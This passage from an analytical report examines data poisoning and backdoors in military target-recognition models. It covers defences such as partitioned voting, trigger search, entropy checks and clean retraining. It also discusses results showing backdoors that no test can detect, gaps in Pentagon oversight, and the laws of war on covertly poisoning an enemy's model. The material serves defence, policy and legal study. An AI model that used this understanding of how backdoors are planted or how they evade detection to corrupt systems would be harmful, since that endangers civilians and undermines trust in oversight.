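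Accuracy suffers because each model learns from so little data, about 98 pictures if 5,000 are split among 51 models. In Levine and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10, a vote of 50 models was right about 70% of the time, whereas a single network trained on all the data normally exceeds 90%. For at least half the test pictures, the vote was guaranteed to tolerate nine added examples, far fewer than the roughly 50 poisoned pictures used in the face-recognition attack. The method may do better in practice than guaranteed, because those 50 pictures would be spread over many parts of the data, and one poisoned picture is probably too few to plant a backdoor in a model. Running 51 models on every video frame also takes about 51 times as much computing as running one, which may be impossible on a drone.

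An army could make the vote harder to corrupt by using its provenance records to divide the data. If everything from one contractor goes into a single part, that contractor can corrupt only one vote, however many false labels it supplies. Repeated recordings of one scene could also be kept together, because a decoy that a drone has filmed for a month could otherwise appear in all 51 parts and influence every model. This approach needs many separate sources of fairly similar size, which an army may not have for rare vehicles.

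The guarantee covers only the examples in the parts, not what a shared pretrained model learned earlier. If all 51 models start from the same poisoned network, they may all respond to the same trigger and vote 51 to 0 for the wrong answer. Training every model from scratch would remove this risk, but with 98 pictures each the models would be almost useless. Developers could instead use several pretrained models from unrelated suppliers, provided the suppliers didn't all collect the same poisoned pictures from the web.

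### Searching a finished model for triggers

An army that buys a finished model can't screen the training data unless the supplier hands the data over, but it can still search the model for a trigger by trial and error. *DeBackdoor* describes a method that needs only a few clean pictures and the ability to run the model.

The search begins with a random pattern. The program adds it to the clean pictures and measures how high the model now scores the suspected false class. It then changes a pixel, or the pattern's shape or position, and measures again. It keeps any change that strengthens the effect. Early on, it also keeps some that weaken it, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a mediocre pattern. This technique is called simulated annealing. If the final pattern changes how the model classifies nearly every picture, the program reports a backdoor.

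The program uses a smoother measure than a count of the pictures that change class, so that it also registers small movements towards the false answer. A small improvement in the pattern usually doesn't change the class of any picture.

*DeBackdoor* reports detecting backdoors almost perfectly across the attacks, models and datasets it covers. The user doesn't need to know the exact trigger but must specify its general type, such as a patch, a blended image, a colour filter or a slight warping. A search among patches is unlikely to find a backdoor that responds to two particular vehicles parked side by side. The search also looks for a trigger that works nearly every time, as most published triggers for classifiers do, but some of the triggers that hide objects from detectors work only about half the time.

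Ordinary training can produce a model that overreacts to a certain pattern, so finding a pattern that fools the model doesn't prove that someone planted it. The cause makes little difference to safety, since an enemy could exploit the weakness either way, but it matters a good deal to an investigator deciding whether to accuse a supplier of sabotage.

TrojAI also found such accidental triggers. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched the programme in 2019 to develop backdoor detectors. Evaluators at NIST ran each detector on unfamiliar models, some clean and some with a backdoor, and had it estimate how likely each was to contain one. The tests covered image classifiers, language models and object detectors. The programme's final report describes two main approaches to detection, searching for the trigger and looking for patterns in the model's parameters that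 indicate a backdoor. It concludes that detection is possible in many cases but that important problems remain unsolved, and it treats "natural" backdoors as one of the complications.

Detectors that examine a model's parameters often have to learn from examples of clean and poisoned models. TrojAI could train as many of these examples as it needed, but an army with a single model from a foreign supplier may have no comparable models for training a detector.

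### Checks while the model is running

Some defences examine each new picture as the model processes it. Chan and colleagues, who tested the four backdoor effects on detectors, also developed one such check, Detector Cleanse. For every box the model draws, it blends in pieces of 100 clean objects, one at a time, and records how the model's answer changes.

Detector Cleanse mixes parts of other objects, such as a dog or a chair, into each box the model detects and measures the average entropy of the model's answers. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads it over several. A normal detection of a truck becomes less certain after the mixing, so its entropy rises. A trigger that produces a false label is such a strong signal that the answer hardly changes, and the entropy stays low. A trigger that hides an object makes the entropy unusually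 high. The program therefore flags a picture if the average entropy for any box is either too low or too high.

Chan and colleagues tested this check on 500 clean pictures and 500 with triggers. At the most lenient setting, it classified 91% of pictures correctly for attacks that invent objects, 90% for attacks that change an object's class and 89% for attacks that hide objects. The published error figures add up to 100% with the accuracy, so they must be shares of all 1,000 pictures, which understates the error rate within each group. The check missed about 13% to 18% of the pictures with triggers and flagged about 5% of the clean ones.

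At that rate, 10,000 clean video frames would produce nearly 500 false warnings, on top of the false targets that analysts already have to review. Running the check only on targets nominated for a strike would be more practical, but it would catch only some invented or relabelled targets and no hidden ones, because nobody nominates a launcher that the model has missed.

### Retraining on trusted data

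If developers suspect a backdoor but can't find it, they may try to remove it by training the model further on clean pictures. The evidence that this works is mixed. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), Truong, Jones and colleagues planted backdoors in three types of network, then retrained them on a clean set a quarter the size of the poisoned one.

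| Network, dataset and trigger | Success before retraining | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, flowers, black square | 75% | 8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, black square | 74% | 4% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, faint waves | 90% | 6% |
| NasNet, flowers, black square | 65% | 18% |

Accuracy on clean pictures stayed about the same or improved slightly. The remaining attack success rates slightly overstate the backdoor's effect, because even an unpoisoned network misclassifies some flowers. In the first row, ordinary mistakes alone would put about 3% of pictures in the attacker's class.

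After retraining, NasNet kept more of its backdoor than the other networks did. Retraining also did not always remove backdoors that used strong triggers covering the whole picture. A person could easily see those triggers, so screening the data beforehand might have caught them.

These results are consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that backdoors in detectors can survive fine-tuning on clean pictures. In both studies, clean training greatly weakened triggers that change an object's class. The triggers that kept working in Chan and colleagues' experiment made the detector report people who weren't there or miss people who were, and a classifier can't make either error.

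Chan and colleagues suggest that a detector must recognise the original object as well as the trigger to change the object's class, and that it learned somewhat different versions of those objects from the clean dataset. The training method may also have contributed, because they fine-tuned with smaller steps than in the original training, which leaves more of the old model intact.

In the simple truck model from earlier, clean retraining has no effect on a backdoor, because clean pictures don't contain the trigger and so leave its weight v unchanged. In a real network, the parameters that recognise the trigger also help process clean pictures, so retraining can change them. This may explain why the results vary so much between networks. An army shouldn't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded detector on its own pictures has made it safe. It could test its retraining procedure by planting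 a harmless trigger in a copy of the model and checking whether retraining removes it, although a different trigger might still survive.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Testing a model by running it can't rule out every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They consider a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer and builds in a check for a digital signature. The company can alter any input slightly so that it contains a valid signature, and the model then gives whatever answer the company wants. Without the secret key, the customer can't find a single input on which the model behaves differently from an honestly trained one, unless they can forge signatures.

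A customer who can read the model's parameters might notice the code that checks the signature. For certain simple networks, Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who can see all the parameters and the training data. To plant it, the company tampers only with the random numbers it uses during training. Detecting the backdoor would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

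Both results assume that the trainer is malicious. An enemy who can only add false pictures to an honest developer's dataset doesn't control the model's design or its random numbers, so the proof doesn't show that ordinary data poisoning is undetectable. A signature also requires precise changes to the input, which would probably be lost when a drone's camera photographs a painted panel. The results matter most when an army buys a finished model, because a clean test report can't replace trust in the supplier or control over the training.

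In 2024, however, Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it, if the correct answers follow a sufficiently simple mathematical rule. Recognising trucks in photographs probably does not follow such a simple rule.

### Sensors, dates and older versions

Each of these methods misses something, so users of a targeting model also need protection against backdoors that get through. A second sensor can help if its model was trained on different data. An army can also log the cases in which its camera and radar models disagree. If they start to disagree about one type of lorry much more often than before, someone should find out why, even if overall accuracy looks normal. An enemy can get round both measures with a decoy that works on both sensors, such as an inflatable launcher fitted with metal reflectors.

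Requiring planners to look at a recent image before approving a strike protects mainly against outdated data. Such a rule might have saved the school at Minab, where satellite images had shown the playground for years. It would help against poisoning only if a person examines the image, because a poisoned model will misclassify a truck in a new photograph just as it did in an old one.

Developers can use a stored copy of the previous model to find a problem and to recover from it. They can run the old and new versions on the same recent video and look at the vehicles the two classify differently, which requires no correct labels. In the earlier truck example, where overall accuracy barely fell, this comparison would show about 320 of every 10,000 civilian trucks changing from "civilian" to "military". It would reveal a backdoor only if the video contained the trigger.

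If the new version turns out to be poisoned, the army can quickly go back to the old one if it has kept the model file, its hash and a list of the training data. It is hard to know how far back to go, and if the poison came with the pretrained model, every version has it. An older version will also be worse at recognising vehicles that the enemy has introduced since. Detections that analysts confirmed while the poisoned model was running need another check before they go into a training set, or the error may return with the next update.

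### Official guidance and Pentagon oversight

NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers most of these technical defences, including data cleaning, robust training and trigger reconstruction. It also describes "poison forensics", or tracing a wrong answer back to the training examples that caused it. The taxonomy discusses the limits of existing defences and doesn't present any of them as a complete solution.

The joint guidance that the NSA, CISA and partner agencies published in May 2025 concentrates on handling data securely. Besides the hashes, signatures and provenance records discussed above, it recommends checking datasets before use, asking model suppliers for assurances about their training data, and watching for changes in the data once a system is running. An army could introduce most of these sensible measures without waiting for new research. But the guidance is only advisory, and it can work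 only if an organisation has people to keep the records and follow up the warnings.

The Pentagon has had too few such people for its own oversight. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, examined how the department carries out its "Responsible AI" policy, which is meant to make its AI systems safe and trustworthy, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and those GAO looked at included automatic target recognition.

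At that time the office in charge of the policy had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Comparing three filled posts with the 378 uses is a little unfair, because the military services and agencies have their own staff to apply the policy. But the council that was supposed to coordinate them did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to GAO findings reported in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during this gap they had run into problems they could have handled better together.

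GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Respondents for four of the projects said they had no requirements matching the Responsible AI principles, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying for data poisoning, because a backdoor that passes every test before deployment may first be triggered in the field. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to show how common these problems are. The review also covered responsible use in general, so it can't show how carefully developers check their training data.

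Meanwhile, the Pentagon is under orders to move faster. Its January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI first" force and sets new timelines for development. GAO says this need not conflict with the Responsible AI policy, because that policy is also meant to speed up adoption by giving soldiers reason to trust their systems. GAO recommended that the Pentagon define the council's responsibilities and how often it meets, and that it address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations.

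## The law on poisoning an opponent's model

Armed forces may want to poison an enemy's models even if they struggle to protect their own. In June 2025 Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposed on Articles of War, a West Point legal forum, that the United States should do this secretly, starting in peacetime. Whether the laws of war would allow it depends largely on what the poisoned model gets wrong.

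### The case for covert poisoning

Conti proposes using the covert-action powers in Title 50 of the US Code, which require the president to approve an operation and the government to notify Congress. Intelligence agencies would lead and the Pentagon would give technical help, as in the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. He hopes poisoned models would misidentify American equipment. He also expects that an enemy that stopped trusting its targeting software would go back to slower human judgement and spend heavily searching for the false data.

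Conti writes that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification" but can't guarantee it. He accepts that a misidentification could lead to physical destruction, and that the enemy might keep using a damaged model and blame the United States for any civilian deaths that resulted. In response, he proposes designing triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations.

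Published experiments give little reason to expect such precision. When the TNO researchers tried to plant a trigger in a detector of military vehicles, the detector often made the same mistake when the trigger was absent. Conti also lists "misfires" among the benefits of poisoning, but a missile fired at the wrong target still does damage where it lands.

Title 50 determines which US officials may approve the operation, but it cannot make the operation lawful under international law. Conti says the laws of war are not binding in peacetime but treats them as a guide to good policy.

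### Before a war begins

International law leaves states considerable freedom to poison an opponent's model in peacetime. In Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether the United States could corrupt data that China uses for AI research. They found no rule against sabotage as such, just as there is none against espionage, and thought poisoning unlikely to count as a use of force under the UN Charter. It could still be unlawful intervention if it coerced China in matters China has the right to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen were discussing how to slow down research, however, and a state that poisoned a neighbour's air-defence model so that it fired at airliners could hardly rely on the same argument.

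The laws of war apply only during armed conflict. In his essay for Articles of War, Samuel White points out that an act committed before a conflict doesn't fall under them just because its harm appears later. He wants to fill this gap with the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision that applies basic humanitarian principles to cases the treaties don't cover. He admits that the clause contains no detailed rules and that, on the orthodox view, it applies only in war.

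The legal gap may be narrower for backdoors than for ordinary label poisoning, which needs no second act to take effect. A state that plants a backdoor in peacetime and shows the trigger to an enemy drone during the war commits a new act, and the laws of war apply to that act.

### Does poisoning count as an attack?

Once a war has begun, the strictest duties to protect civilians apply to poisoning only if it counts as an "attack". An attacker must verify the target, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and take steps to reduce that harm. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains these rules, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". The United States has not joined the treaty, but customary law imposes many of the same duties.

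Adding a false label to training data doesn't immediately hurt anyone. Cyber operations raised the same difficulty, and lawyers mostly resolved it by looking at the consequences. In Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), Major Emily Bobenrieth explains that the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding expert study, counts a cyber operation as an attack if planners could reasonably expect it to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Most of the experts would count a loss of function as damage only if the repair required new physical parts. An army can replace a corrupted model by copying a file, so on this view, whether the poisoning counts as an attack depends on what the model does before it is replaced. States still disagree about how much harm is required, and the dispute came up again at the conference described in Articles of War's *CyCon 2026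 Series*.

According to White, wartime poisoning can still be an attack even if there is a delay before it takes effect. The question is harder because the enemy makes its own decision to fire. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) that the answer depends on the harm the poisoner intends or could reasonably foresee. He sorts countermeasures against military AI by their aim.

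| What the poisoner wants the enemy's model to do | Is the poisoner attacking? |
|---|---|
| Fire on the enemy's own forces | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and unlawfully |
| Fire on anything except the poisoner's forces | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Miss the poisoner's forces | Usually not |
| Become less accurate in general | If harm is reasonably foreseeable |

Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely to count as an attack than other countermeasures, because so much time may pass before anyone uses the model. In his example, a state makes a model more likely to fire, but the enemy won't use it until next month and may choose where. He thinks the harm is then too uncertain for the state to weigh against a military advantage. A backdoor is the form of poisoning most likely to count as an attack, because the poisoner controls when and how the model fails. So the narrow triggers that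 Conti recommends to protect civilians would also make it harder to deny that the United States was carrying out an attack.

If poisoning isn't an attack, the poisoner doesn't have to weigh civilian deaths against military gains. He must still take constant care to spare civilians, and may not go ahead when the poisoning will obviously cause weapons to fire in a crowded street. One weakness of a test based on foresight is that a state could try to reduce its duties by learning as little as possible about how the enemy will use the model. The word "reasonably" limits this, because the test then also covers what a sensible planner would have foreseen.

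### Missed tanks and misidentified buses

Suppose a state could poison an enemy's model to make it either miss tanks or classify buses as tanks.

Poisoning an enemy's model so that it overlooks tanks is close to camouflage, because if the poisoning works, the enemy does not fire on them. Kwik notes that some lawyers might call even this an attack if it did enough damage to the enemy's operations. But the poisoner could then meet an attacker's duties fairly easily, because the error adds little danger to civilians and may even reduce it, as the earlier truck example shows. In each poisoned case below, a fifth of the examples under one label are false.

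| Training data | Military trucks detected, out of 100 | Civilian trucks flagged, out of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 98 | 225 |
| Military trucks labelled "civilian" | 95 | 81 |
| Civilian trucks labelled "military" | 99 | 543 |

Hiding military trucks cuts the false alarms by almost two-thirds, because the model then requires stronger evidence before it labels anything military. The effect may be less clear-cut in a real network, and an army that noticed the missing trucks might lower its display threshold, which would bring false alarms back. A tank that the model misses could also shell a town, but that would be a separate attack with its own legal limits.

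Making the model classify buses as tanks directs the enemy's weapons at civilians. If the poisoner wants the passengers dead, perhaps to discredit the enemy, he is attacking civilians, which the Protocol forbids and may be a war crime. Even if he says he only wanted the enemy to waste missiles, he can foresee that buses will have people in them without knowing the date or the town, so the uncertainty in Kwik's example of the overeager model gives him much less of an excuse.

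It also doesn't help the poisoner's legal case that the effects are only statistical. Suppose enemy drones film 1,000 buses a day and the poisoned model calls 1% of them tanks, producing ten false alarms. If reviewers reject 98% of these, the enemy strikes one bus every five days. If they reject 80%, it strikes two a day. The risk to any one bus is small, but within a month some passengers will almost certainly die. The poisoner can't weigh those deaths against the military advantage, because he doesn't know how many false alarms the reviewers reject. He also can't see which buses are full or call off a strike.

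The best defence for the poisoner in the bus example is that the enemy would have fired the missiles anyway. Kwik recounts that during the Second World War, false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake, presumably because Britain wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer whom Kwik cites, calls this a "parry" that redirects violence away from its intended object, and wouldn't treat the person who does it as the attacker. But the poisoner has also chosen what the enemy will hit instead. He could make the enemy waste just as many missiles by poisoning the model to detect tanks in empty fields, much as if he had set out inflatable tanks.

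Where the attacker inserts the false data also matters. Conti would poison only military systems, and false labels inside a closed military dataset may stay there. False pictures on the public web could cause civilian software to make the same mistake, and White warns that developers may never fully remove it. The Protocol forbids methods of attack whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires, so poisoning public data to cause strikes on the wrong targets would be especially hard to justify.

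### Ruses and perfidy

Deceiving an enemy is usually lawful. Camouflage, decoys and false radio signals are *ruses*, and poisoning a model so that it fails to recognise tanks seems to be one too. *Perfidy* means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, intending to betray that belief. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids killing, injuring or capturing people by perfidy. The usual example is a soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots.

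Whether the poisoning is lawful may therefore depend on the label the poisoner chooses. If the model labels a tank as bare ground, he has hidden the tank, but if it labels the tank as an ambulance, he has exploited the protection that the law gives to the wounded. That looks like perfidy if the tank then kills soldiers who held their fire. If the tank just drives away, the Protocol's ban probably doesn't apply, though Kwik would still call it "simple perfidy" and considers it harmful to the law.

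In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that nobody can commit perfidy against a machine alone, because software has no beliefs to betray. He thought the case for perfidy was stronger if a human operator had called off the strike. He has since taken a broader view with White and Dora Velenczei in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026). They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian codes and then launches drones at the troops whose system held its fire. They consider this perfidy because the law required the system to hold its fire and the enemy exploited that.

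White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that if it were lawful to trick a system into treating a military target as protected, an army that trained its systems to respect ambulances would be more vulnerable than one that didn't, and armies would have a reason to stop training them that way. This is a strong argument for reading the ban on perfidy broadly. However, the treaty refers to what an adversary believes, and they cite no court that has extended it to machines.

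Their article deals with signals sent to a working system, but its reasoning seems to cover training data too. Intent might be easier to prove in a poisoning case, because someone who relabels tanks as ambulances knows which protection he is abusing. A soldier whose uniform fools a finished model may not know whether the model classifies him as an aid worker or fails to detect him.

A poisoner might also make a model falsely detect civilians around an arms depot so that the enemy calls off a strike. Kwik is inclined not to call this human shielding, because it puts no real civilians in danger, but he thinks lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

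### What the user of a model owes civilians

An enemy's tampering doesn't release an army from its own duties. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful. The Pentagon's own rules require a legal review before it buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Bobenrieth notes that software that doesn't count as a weapon may not go through the same review. A program that only recommends targets could go without that review, even though a wrong recommendation may lead to a strike.

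A single review is also poorly suited to a model that developers keep retraining, since the next batch of data may be corrupt. Buchan (2026) argues that legal reviews can help show commanders how to use technologies such as AI lawfully. For a targeting model, a useful review might give them the sources of the training data and the conditions in which the model is untested.

Kwik would judge an army that fails to detect poisoned data by how much care it took. One that recklessly approves a model built from unsafe data is more clearly at fault than one that took every reasonable step and still missed a well-hidden backdoor. Commanders may trust the review of a model, but they have to react if the model behaves strangely in the field. In a discussion Bobenrieth summarises, experts said that a state can't hand its legal duties to an ally whose AI supplied the intelligence.

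Before an attack, an army must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) argues that better tools for checking where an image came from change what is feasible. The legal test is whether a commander acted reasonably on the information available at the time, so ignorance becomes a weaker excuse as such checks get easier.

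Legal comment on the Minab strike suggests how lawyers might treat corrupt data, although the known cause of that strike was an outdated record. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), Marta Bo argues that giving a targeting system outdated data would itself breach the duty to take feasible precautions, and she criticises the apparent failure to cross-check the data. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), also refuses to call the strike a blameless mistake.

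Such a breach is a war crime only if committed with intent or recklessness, but Bo says a gross failure to verify can be evidence of either. She finds it hard to believe that the planners at Minab didn't at least accept the risk of hitting civilians. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the preliminary reports available in March. A prosecutor would have a better case against an army that knew its training data was suspect and kept using the model.

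Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (April 2026) proposes requiring targeting algorithms to pass a test showing that they don't recommend strikes when a red cross, red crescent or red crystal is present. Commanders would also have to confirm that each system accounts for aid groups and civilian conditions in their region. According to the article, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that its algorithms recognise aid workers.

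The test would be cheap and, with enough pictures, would catch a model that had never learned the emblems. A model that wrongly recommends strikes on 1% of marked vehicles has a 37% chance of passing a test with 100 pictures and a 5% chance with 300. The test would miss a backdoor unless the pictures contained the trigger, and it wouldn't protect buses or schools, which normally carry no emblem. Just Security acknowledges that enemies may misuse emblems or poison training data, but argues that their crimes don't end an army's duty to protect civilians.

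### Who answers for the strike

If a poisoned model classifies a bus as a tank and an officer approves the strike, the state that poisoned the model and the state that used it have both contributed to the passengers' deaths. Under the Oslo Manual, a non-binding expert text from 2020, an outsider is responsible if he deliberately steers another state's weapon towards chosen targets or civilians, or intends it to strike indiscriminately. If he foresees indiscriminate strikes but doesn't intend them, an attacker's duties appear to stay with the weapon's user. Kwik would transfer those duties to the outsider in that case too, because even a careful user may be unable to detect the tampering. He rightly does not absolve the user, who may be the only one who can still stop the strike.

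Boothby returned to the problem in *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026). He sees a strong case for calling a state the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it to cause harm, and a weak one if it only deflects the missile. He finds the cases in between difficult, and most poisoning is among them. He also asks whether a criminal court should treat the person who fired or the person who interfered as the perpetrator. An officer who honestly believed the bus was a tank would normally lack the necessary intent, and investigators might never identify the person who changed the labels.

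Responsibility is even less clear when the model only advises a human operator. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024), Kwik asks whether the operator acted reasonably in following the corrupted advice, and whether the poisoner could have foreseen that the operator would follow it. The experiments in which volunteers reversed most of their identifications after a robot disagreed suggest that a poisoner could foresee this, and they give the operator's own commanders reason to expect it too.

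Kwik would infer the poisoner's intent from technical evidence, since someone who controls a backdoor almost certainly wanted the result. But ordinary training can also create triggers by accident, and the army that fired is usually the only party with the model and its records. That army also has an interest in blaming the enemy. A government that had secretly poisoned the model, as Conti proposes, would find it hard to show which deaths it had not caused. Human Rights Watch points out a state that breaks the laws of war owes full reparation, but the passengers' families would first have to establish which state broke them.
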